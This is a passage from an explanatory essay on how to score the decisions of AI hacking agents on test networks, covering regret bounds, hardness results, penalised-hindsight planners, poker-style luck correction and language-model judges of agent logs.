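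Beukman and colleagues' alternative starts the same way. Once the agent has done what it can on the environments with the highest regret, the program sets aside every environment that the agent can't tell apart from those and repeats the process on the rest. Agents trained this way always pulled the right lever when it was visible, and guessed as well as agents trained with the standard method when it wasn't. In a similar test with a simulated walking robot, the standard method scored −50 and the alternative scored 257.

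The researchers designed these experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and note that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. It is more likely to be a problem in network attacks, because hidden configurations are a large part of the task. An evaluator who selected test networks by hindsight regret would favour those with the most look-alike servers. With 100 such servers, even the perfect searcher has an average regret of 51.5 − 2 = 49.5.

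Selecting by regret also reintroduces a distribution. Without the scan, the irreducible regret in the two-route example is the smaller of 3p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 1/4. A program that maximises regret would therefore produce a mix in which a quarter of the networks favour A, regardless of how common such networks are elsewhere. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to subtract the irreducible part, which can't be calculated without a starting belief.

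For generated ranges, the generator's distribution is the best starting belief. Anyone with the generator can check it, and the agents' averages over many new networks will approach the standard's predicted values. For a hand-built range, an expert's interval is better than a single number because it shows the expert's uncertainty. Worst-case figures are also useful when rare failures matter.

### When an agent beats the standard

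An agent that stays below the information-relative optimum over many new networks must know something that the starting belief leaves out.

For example, suppose the target's visible behaviour contains a clue that matches the hidden setting 90% of the time, and the evaluator doesn't know about it. An agent that learned to read the clue in training can take A when the clue is favourable and B otherwise, without scanning. On favourable networks it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and on unfavourable ones 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1. Its overall average is

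0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 4.1 = 3.26

which is well below the supposed optimum of 3.6.

An agent that recognizes each network from its training data or finds a published solution can do even better, averaging 3.1, the same as someone with the map. The evaluator can test for this by generating new networks with the same program. Memorized answers don't help on these, as the results of the agent trained on four fixed networks showed, but the clue still does. To test whether the agent has learned only the patterns of one generator, the evaluator can change those patterns, for instance by raising the limit of five hosts per subnet.

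Knowledge that passes both tests is a real advantage, and anyone estimating how dangerous the agent is should count it. To judge the agent's decisions, an evaluator should add the clue to the starting belief and recompute the optimum. Suppose an agent averages 3.5. If it could read the clue, the right standard is 3.26, and the agent lost 0.24 through poor choices. Against a standard of 3.6, which leaves out the clue, the same agent would seem to beat the best possible policy.

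## Estimating the best achievable cost when it cannot be computed

The information-relative optimum takes a few lines of arithmetic for two routes or ten look-alike servers, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a range with dozens of hosts. An evaluator can still find upper and lower bounds on the optimum, and can estimate how good a single decision was without knowing it.

### Why exact computation fails

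Fried, Shimony and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012) that the Canadian traveller's problem with known probabilities is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. No one knows a fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

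The proof starts with a variant in which roads are one-way and the state of one road can depend on others, and turns a logic puzzle into a road map of this kind. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false". An opponent and a solver take turns setting the variables, and the solver wins if every clause is true. The question is whether the solver can always win.

On the map, each variable is a fork with a "true" road and a "false" road. Snow blocks one of them if the variable belongs to the opponent, and the driver chooses between them if it belongs to the solver. Each road passes a side road for every clause that its value makes true, and the driver can see whether that side road is open. The map ends with two roads, only one of which is open. Which one is open depends on whether the number of clauses with open side roads is odd or even. A driver who has seen a side road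 for every clause knows which final road to take and finishes at a cost of 0, but a driver who has missed a clause has to guess, and a wrong guess adds a cost of 1.

The driver can also take a direct road to the destination at a tiny cost. The driver should ignore this road only if the solver can always win, so even finding the best first move is as hard as solving the puzzle.

This proof doesn't carry over directly to network attacks, because an attacker keeps every host already taken and could explore both roads at a fork. Another result from Fried and colleagues is closer to the attacker's situation. If the routes to the destination share no roads, a computer can find the best policy quickly. If the driver can also check a distant road's state at some added cost, as an attacker does with a scan, the problem becomes NP-hard even on these simple maps, so nobody knows a fast method for solving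 it.

### Solving one machine at a time

Hardness results describe the worst cases, and a particular network may be easy. In practice, though, Sarraute and colleagues could solve their full POMDP only for networks of up to about six machines. For larger networks, they solve a separate POMDP for each machine and combine the results in four steps:

1. Split the network at its bottlenecks, meaning subnetworks that every attack on some further part must pass through. Whatever an attacker can earn behind a bottleneck counts as an extra reward for taking it.
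2. Where several paths lead to a valuable subnetwork, evaluate each path and keep the best.
3. Within a subnetwork, try each machine as the first target. After taking it, the attacker can reach the others without going through the firewall.
4. For each machine, solve a small POMDP and store the answer in case the same problem comes up again.

Splitting at bottlenecks doesn't make the estimate less accurate, but choosing single paths and single first targets can. The best paths to two targets may share their first hops, and the method then counts the effort for those hops twice. An attacker with one very promising exploit might also do best to try it on every machine before trying anything else, but the method doesn't include that strategy.

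Both errors make the attack look less profitable than it could be. If the single-machine solutions don't overestimate profit either, the method's estimate never exceeds the profit an attacker can achieve, so its cost estimate is never below the true optimum.

The calculation always took less than 37 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time with around 100 machines and 100 exploits. On the small networks where Sarraute and colleagues could also solve the full model, the method lost 1.96% of the attack's value on average and 14.1% in the worst case. The average loss was 4.37% on networks of six machines, the largest they compared, so it may be larger on a network of 100.

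These percentages also make wasted effort look small. The two target machines were worth 9,000 and 5,000 points, while a port scan or an exploit cost 10. An attacker who takes both targets but wastes 20 such actions loses 200 of 14,000 points, or 1.4%. An evaluator who wants to score routes should compare only the costs.

### An upper bound from any policy that works

The expected cost of any policy is an upper bound on the optimal expected cost, because no policy can do better than the optimum. The policy can come from a planner like the one above, a trained agent or a human expert. It must start with no more information than the agent being scored, which rules out experts who have seen the map and programs that have practised on the same network. Its average cost must also be measured from real attempts. AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate of what an expert would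 need, so it isn't an upper bound.

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) provide figures of this kind in *The MAL Simulator*. Their simulator builds attack graphs from a description of a network. They modelled a network of 37 virtual machines and made 30 smaller variants of it, with about 800 attack steps each. An attacker had to read and change data on the hosts. It saw only the parts of the network next to what it had already taken, and its attempts could fail by chance. It lost 1 point for each step that didn't reach a goal.

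They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker on 15 of the variants, then tested it ten times on each of the other 15. They compared it with three simple search methods.

| Attacker | Average return on 15 unseen variants |
|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | −301 |
| Breadth-first search (nearest steps first) | −717 |
| Random search | −736 |
| Depth-first search (one path at a time) | −797 |

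The margins of error are between 10 and 16 points, so the trained attacker is clearly better. Each run ended when the attacker had reached every goal, so all four collected the same rewards. The 416-point gap between the trained attacker and breadth-first search therefore comes from the extra steps that breadth-first search took.

But the best possible policy might average −290 or −100. Nyberg and colleagues report no figure for it. They were not very surprised by the result, because the search methods have no way of deciding which steps matter. Outperforming those methods is therefore weak evidence of choosing steps well. The comparison does lower the upper bound on the optimal cost to about 301, from the 717 given by breadth-first search alone.

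A measured average can also fall below the optimum by luck. In the pure-chance version of the two-route example, the best policy is to try A first, which costs 3.8 on average. Over ten runs, however, this policy has a 35% chance of averaging 3.4 or less, which happens whenever A works at least four times. An evaluator who tests many policies and keeps the one with the lowest average is especially likely to pick one that got lucky, and should run it again on new networks before using its average as a bound.

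### A lower bound from a planner who pays for hindsight

The average hindsight optimum is a lower bound on the best achievable cost, but it can be far below that cost. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) raises the bound by letting a planner see the hidden facts but penalizing it for using them.

After each action, the planner pays a penalty:

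penalty = expected remaining cost before seeing the result − remaining cost after the actual result

The expectation uses only what the agent would know, so the penalty adds to the cost after good news and subtracts from it after bad news. Brown and colleagues call the penalty ideal when the formula uses the true lowest remaining costs, V*.

In the pure-chance version, the remaining cost after trying A is 0 if it works and 4 if it fails, so the average is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The ideal penalty for trying A is 2.8 − 0 = 2.8 when it works and 2.8 − 4 = −1.2 when it fails. Route B always works, so it has no penalty. The planner has A's outcome in advance and picks the lower-cost option in each case.

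| Share of the ideal penalty | A will work: try A | A will fail: try A, then B | Either way: straight to B | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 |
| Half | 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 | 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 | 4 | 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.52 |
| All | 1 + 2.8 = 3.8 | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Double | 1 + 5.6 = 6.6 | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 | 4 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2.6 = 3.02 |

With the full penalty, the planner tries A whether or not it will work, as the best policy without hindsight does. Min and colleagues explain that the ideal penalty exactly cancels the advantage of knowing the future, so the planner has no reason to depart from that policy.

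The bound is valid for any share because the penalty averages zero for anyone who doesn't use the hidden facts (0.3 × 2.8 − 0.7 × 1.2 = 0). The best policy without hindsight therefore still costs 3.8 on average after penalties. The planner could follow that policy too, so its lowest average cost can't be above 3.8. The bound still holds if the penalty is doubled, but the planner then has a new way to lower its average cost, which is to try A when it will fail and collect the refund.

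Computing the ideal penalty requires V*, which is what the evaluator doesn't have. An estimate will do, though. Suppose the evaluator thinks that an agent whose attempt at A has failed will need 3 more, when the true figure is 4. The penalty becomes 2.1 when A works and −0.9 when it fails, and the bound is

0.3 × (1 + 2.1) + 0.7 × 4 = 3.73

so an error of a quarter in the estimate lowers the bound by only 0.07.

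Brown and colleagues tested the method on a shop that has to order stock without knowing how demand is distributed. An exact solution over ten periods would have taken about a trillion optimisations. They estimated the remaining costs by looking no more than two periods ahead and obtained tight bounds with little extra computation.

The shop learns about demand whatever it orders, but a network attacker's beliefs depend on which hosts it has scanned and which exploits it has tried. The penalty depends on those beliefs, so the planner can no longer use a shortest-path algorithm and has to search through sequences of actions. An evaluator can also show the planner only some of the hidden facts, such as the network's configuration but not the chance events. With the same estimates of remaining cost, the resulting lower bound is at least as high as the one from revealing everything, but the planner's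 problem is harder. With no penalty, revealing only the configuration gives the average full-map optimum.

The method needs correct probabilities. If A works 30% of the time but the evaluator assumes 20%, the evaluator calculates an expected remaining cost of 3.2 after trying A. The penalised cost of trying A is then 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 when it works and 5 + 3.2 − 4 = 4.2 when it fails. The planner therefore goes straight to B every time, and the "lower bound" is 4, above the true optimum of 3.8.

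When both bounds are sound, they limit how much an agent can have wasted. An agent that always goes straight to B costs 4. If the evaluator has only the lower bound of 3.52, the agent's information-relative regret is at most 0.48. Its true regret is 0.2. If the two bounds are close together, Brown and colleagues recommend accepting the policy as good enough. If they are far apart, the evaluator can look for a better policy, a better penalty or both.

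### Continuing a run from a saved state

Bounds on a whole run don't show which decision was bad. To find out, an evaluator can save the range's state just before a decision, force the agent to take each option in turn, let it finish the run several times after each one, and compare the average costs. An option's average cost minus the lowest average estimates its decision loss.

Restoring the saved network for each continuation reintroduces hindsight, because the hidden setting is the same every time. If that setting favours A, trying A looks best no matter how many continuations the evaluator runs.

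The evaluator should restore what the agent had observed and redraw everything else from the belief the agent should have held at that point. In the two-route example, the network would be favourable in 30% of the continuations and unfavourable in the rest. Scanning first then correctly has the lowest average cost.

Later in a run, the redrawn networks must also fit what has happened so far. The evaluator can ensure this by generating networks from the starting belief, repeating the agent's actions on each, and discarding any network that gives different results. In the single-machine example, an evaluator who skipped this check after the first exploit failed would give the second a 20% chance of working instead of 5%. When the log is long, however, almost no generated network will fit, so the evaluator will need a program that builds matching networks directly.

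The evaluator needs far fewer continuations to compare the options if it tries every option on the same redrawn networks. Trying A costs 0.5 less than scanning first on a favourable network and 0.5 more on an unfavourable one. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.46, so 21 networks are enough to measure its average of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. With separate networks for each option, the same precision takes 525 continuations per option, because the evaluator also has to average out the much larger cost difference between favourable and unfavourable networks.

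Comparing two options on even 21 networks takes 42 continuations. If each one cost $168, the median price of a full GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, judging a single decision would cost about $7,000. An evaluator can save money by checking only the decisions that look doubtful or by using a cheaper program to finish the runs.

The choice of program affects the result because the averages measure how good each option is when that program finishes the run. Suppose the program ignores scan results and always takes B. Scanning then has a cost of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 and looks like the worst option, although it is the best for an agent that uses the result. Scanning also looks wasteful if the program can see the hidden facts.

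### Taking the luck out of a score

Poker researchers have a method for getting more information from the runs they already have. In 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance because luck in the cards affects the results so much.

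*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects each result for luck. For every chance event, it estimates how much better or worse the player's position looks afterward than it did on average beforehand, and subtracts that difference from the result. A player who wins with excellent cards therefore gets less credit than one who wins with poor cards.

For costs, the correction has the same form as the penalty in the last method, except that the evaluator applies it to the agent's own cost instead of a planner's. In the pure-chance version with exact values, the correction removes all the luck from a single run, because an agent that tries A gets a corrected cost of 3.8 whether A works (1 + 2.8) or fails (5 − 1.2).

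With the rough estimate of 3 for the remaining cost after a failure, the adjusted costs are 3.1 and 4.1. They still average 3.8, and their standard deviation is 0.46 instead of 1.83, so an evaluator needs only a sixteenth as many runs for the same precision. Before the correction, an agent that tries A first had a 38% chance of looking worse than one that goes straight to B after ten runs. After it, this happens only if A never works in the ten runs, which has a probability of 3%. (If A works exactly once, the two agents tie.)

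AIVAT also removes luck that comes from the players. Good poker players act partly at random, and an evaluator who knows the probabilities can treat a player's choice like a dealt card. The evaluator can also average over all the cards the player might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em between two copies of the same program. The table gives the standard deviation of the result of one hand.

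| Method | Standard deviation, in chips |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 |
| Correcting for chance events only | 21.29 |
| Also averaging over the player's possible cards | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

AIVAT cuts the standard deviation by 69%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many poker hands. In a much smaller poker game with nearly exact value estimates, the reduction was 99.8%. It fell to between 48% and 75% when one player used a very different strategy from the one used to make the estimates.

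An evaluator of hacking agents would probably gain less. The full method needs the probabilities behind at least one player's choices, and the evaluator can't directly observe how likely a language model was to choose a different exploit. They would have to estimate this by putting the agent in the same position many times and counting how often it made each choice. Without those probabilities, the evaluator can correct only for chance events, which lowered the standard deviation by just 18% in no-limit poker.

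The probabilities of chance events are a bigger problem. The odds for a deck of cards are known, but an exploit's success rate has to be estimated from repeated trials. If the assumed rate for A is 20% when the true rate is 30%, the corrected cost is 4.2 in every run, but that figure is wrong.

Hidden settings cause another problem on a fixed range. With exact values, the correction also removes the luck of facing a favourable network, and trying A comes out at 3.8 on any range. With the rough estimate of 3, trying A comes out at 3.1 in every run on a favourable range and 4.1 in every run on an unfavourable one.

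The value estimates can also be abused. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, and chose value estimates that made the corrected results vary as little as possible. In those results, all 14 players won more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, when poker players consider even 100 immense. They cannot all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, Kim and Sandholm produced apparent proof that every player had won, and also that every player had lost.

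Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to fix the value estimates before looking at the results. An evaluator could do this by publishing the attack graph, the probabilities and the estimated remaining costs before the first run. Kim and Sandholm also show that giving less weight to results with uncertain value estimates can reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but the weighting may bias the average.

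### Judges who cannot see what happened next

All these methods need a model of the network with probabilities and costs. If nobody has one, the evaluator can ask a person or a language model to judge the agent's choices from the log. Knowing how a run ended biases such judgments, so the judge should see only what the agent had seen when it made each choice.

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models agree with human experts when judging a hacking agent's logs. The agent attacked a practice network of five machines and averaged 138 tool calls per run. Security experts broke down a good penetration test into yes-or-no requirements, such as staying away from a forbidden account or not repeating a scan. The language-model judges searched the log and decided whether the agent had met each requirement.

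The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the experts on 85% of the requirements. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. It cost about $9 per run, while an expert cost roughly $94. But the test covered only three runs, and Claude scored 0.50 on requirements about operational security, such as checking for monitoring software, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 on them. All the models tested are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

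Some of the errors came from poor searching. Weaker judges looked at a few tool calls, found no sign of the forbidden account and passed the agent, leaving more than a hundred other calls unread. Others came from vague wording. One judge failed an agent for scanning too little, though the requirement only prohibited repeat scans. Caldwell and colleagues found that more specific requirements corrected such mistakes.

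A model's agreement with experts on requirements doesn't show that it can judge decisions. The experts and the models could both check whether an agent touched a forbidden account, because they saw the whole log. But whether the agent should have scanned before trying A depends on what it could have known.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right setup. It tested model judges on customer-support and programming agents, showing the judges only each step and what the agent had before it. Each judgment was independent. When the strongest judge reported an error, human reviewers agreed with its location about 88% of the time, but fully accepted the judge's reasoning only about 65% of the time.

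The human reviewers had seen the rest of the run, so hindsight may have influenced their verdicts. They checked only the steps that a judge had marked as errors, so a judge would get no credit for correctly accepting a reasonable step that turned out badly. The reviewers spent 20 to 30 minutes on each run.

Showing a judge the rest of the run changes its ratings. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether actions in simulated household tasks had helped to achieve the goal. All the runs compared had succeeded. One model's average rating rose from 0.41 when it saw the run only up to the action to 0.59 when it saw the whole run, and the other five models' ratings also rose.

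Later events are good evidence of whether an action helped, so the higher ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. They would be mistakes if the question were whether the agent chose well. The wording of the question therefore matters as much as the information the model sees. When the same model saw whole runs and was asked whether each action had helped, it rated actions that completed part of the task 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed.

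A judge of route choice needs the goal, the costs, the starting belief, the log up to the decision and a list of the available actions. The judge should estimate the expected cost of each action before learning which one the agent took. The evaluator must remove anything that gives away the ending, including the configuration file, a summary at the top of the log or a step number such as "12 of 13". A model should judge each decision in a new session. A person can go through the log in order if each rating is final before the next result appears.

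If a model judges all 138 steps of a run and rereads the log from the start up to the current step each time, it reads about 70 times as much text as the log contains, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

Telling a judge to ignore the outcome is easier than removing it, but evaluators should test whether the instruction works. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a suitable design, comparing the probabilities that models give before an outcome with those they give afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore what happened. The evaluator can also check a judge's reasons for facts the agent couldn't have had. *GroundEval* (2026) describes an automatic check of this kind for office agents, based on a record of who could access which documents and when.

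Human experts can agree closely when they have the same information. In *PentestEval* (2025), three penetration testers ranked the possible attacks in the same situation, and their agreement was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But the testers also carried out the attacks until they succeeded. If they ranked the attacks afterwards, they may have agreed partly because they knew what worked.

A model judge may have the same advantage on a public practice network, since its training data could include published solutions. Hiding the end of the log doesn't remove that advantage. To find out how far to trust a judge, an evaluator can first test it on new, randomly generated networks of a few machines. These are small enough to solve exactly, so the evaluator can compare the judge's ratings with the true decision losses.
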